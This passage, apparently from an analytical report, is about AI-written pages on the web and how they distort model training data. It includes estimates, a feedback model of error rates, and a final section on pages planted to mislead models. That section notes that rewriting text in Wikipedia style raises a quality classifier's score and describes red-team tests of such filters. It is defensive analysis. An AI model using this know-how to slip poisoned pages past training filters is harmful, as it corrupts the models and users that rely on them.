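$$\frac{0.27 - 0.045}{0.725 - 0.045} \approx 0.33$$

Their full model adds a second detector and lets the error rates vary with a page's language, length and website. The second row is weaker because the detection rate varied from 66% to 100% across English test collections, and for other languages they had to use a single rate of 36.3%.

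A Pew study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), gives a much lower estimate than 32.8%. It found signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 random English pages from July 2026. Missed AI-written pages explain only part of the difference, because correcting for a detection rate of 72.5% would raise the 10% to about 14%. The two teams used the same open detector but set different thresholds, and they may have included different kinds of pages.

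Pew found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the pages with a detectable date after ChatGPT's launch. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* also gives an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI mainly wrote 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026. The AI-written share should be higher among new articles than across the whole web, which still contains many pages from before 2022.

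The effect on errors depends on how models write. Let *h* be the rate at which people make a certain mistake, *a* the share of AI-written text, and *m*(*e*) the rate at which a model makes the mistake after training on data with error rate *e*. The next collection then has the error rate

$$e_{t+1} = (1-a)\,h + a\,m(e_t)$$

Suppose people mistakenly call 60% of thick overshirts "coats", and AI writes 24% of the descriptions. A model that copies the proportions in its training data leaves the error rate at 60%. A model that always writes the most common name raises it to about 70%. If people made the mistake only 40% of the time, the same model would lower the rate to about 30%. Feedback can therefore reduce errors that most people avoid while increasing those that most people make. Whether the rate rises or falls, a transition matrix estimated from last year's pages would be wrong for this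 year's.

AI-written pages also make several labels per example less useful, because shops that use the same model to write their product descriptions don't make independent errors.

Web-scraped data lack a record of which pages, or parts of pages, a model wrote. Publishers could record this when they post a page, which would be more reliable than detecting AI-written text later. To measure how this text affects new models, developers could adapt DataComp's design and train the same model on matched collections with different shares of AI-written text. Comparing crawls from 2021 and 2026 would not isolate the effect, because much else on the web changed in between.

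### Pages planted to mislead

Some people publish pages to influence the models that learn from them. A fixed noise matrix can't represent the resulting errors, because they depend on the developer's defences. Careless sellers don't change their mistakes when a developer installs a new filter, but someone who wants false pages in the training data can study the filter and adapt. A filter's past success on planted pages is therefore a poor guide to its future performance.

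Quality filters can be vulnerable because they respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia raises its score from a classifier meant to recognise educational content, and warns that malicious actors could exploit such weaknesses.

Random checks are unlikely to find planted pages. If one page in 100,000 is planted, a check of 1,000 random pages has about a 1% chance of including one. Yet a few pages could make up most of what the web contains on an obscure subject. Checks should therefore concentrate on subjects with few independent sources, and checkers need a record of who controls each page and when its content changed. DataComp provides a small part of such a record. It distributes links instead of pictures, with a digital fingerprint of each picture so that users can detect whether somebody has replaced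 it. The fingerprint does not help them detect a picture that was misleading from the start.

Developers can get some of the missing information about the filter by experiment. They can ask colleagues to write harmless marked pages and try to get them past the filter, then count how many get through. The count is a lower bound on what a determined outsider could achieve, since outsiders may think of methods that the colleagues did not.
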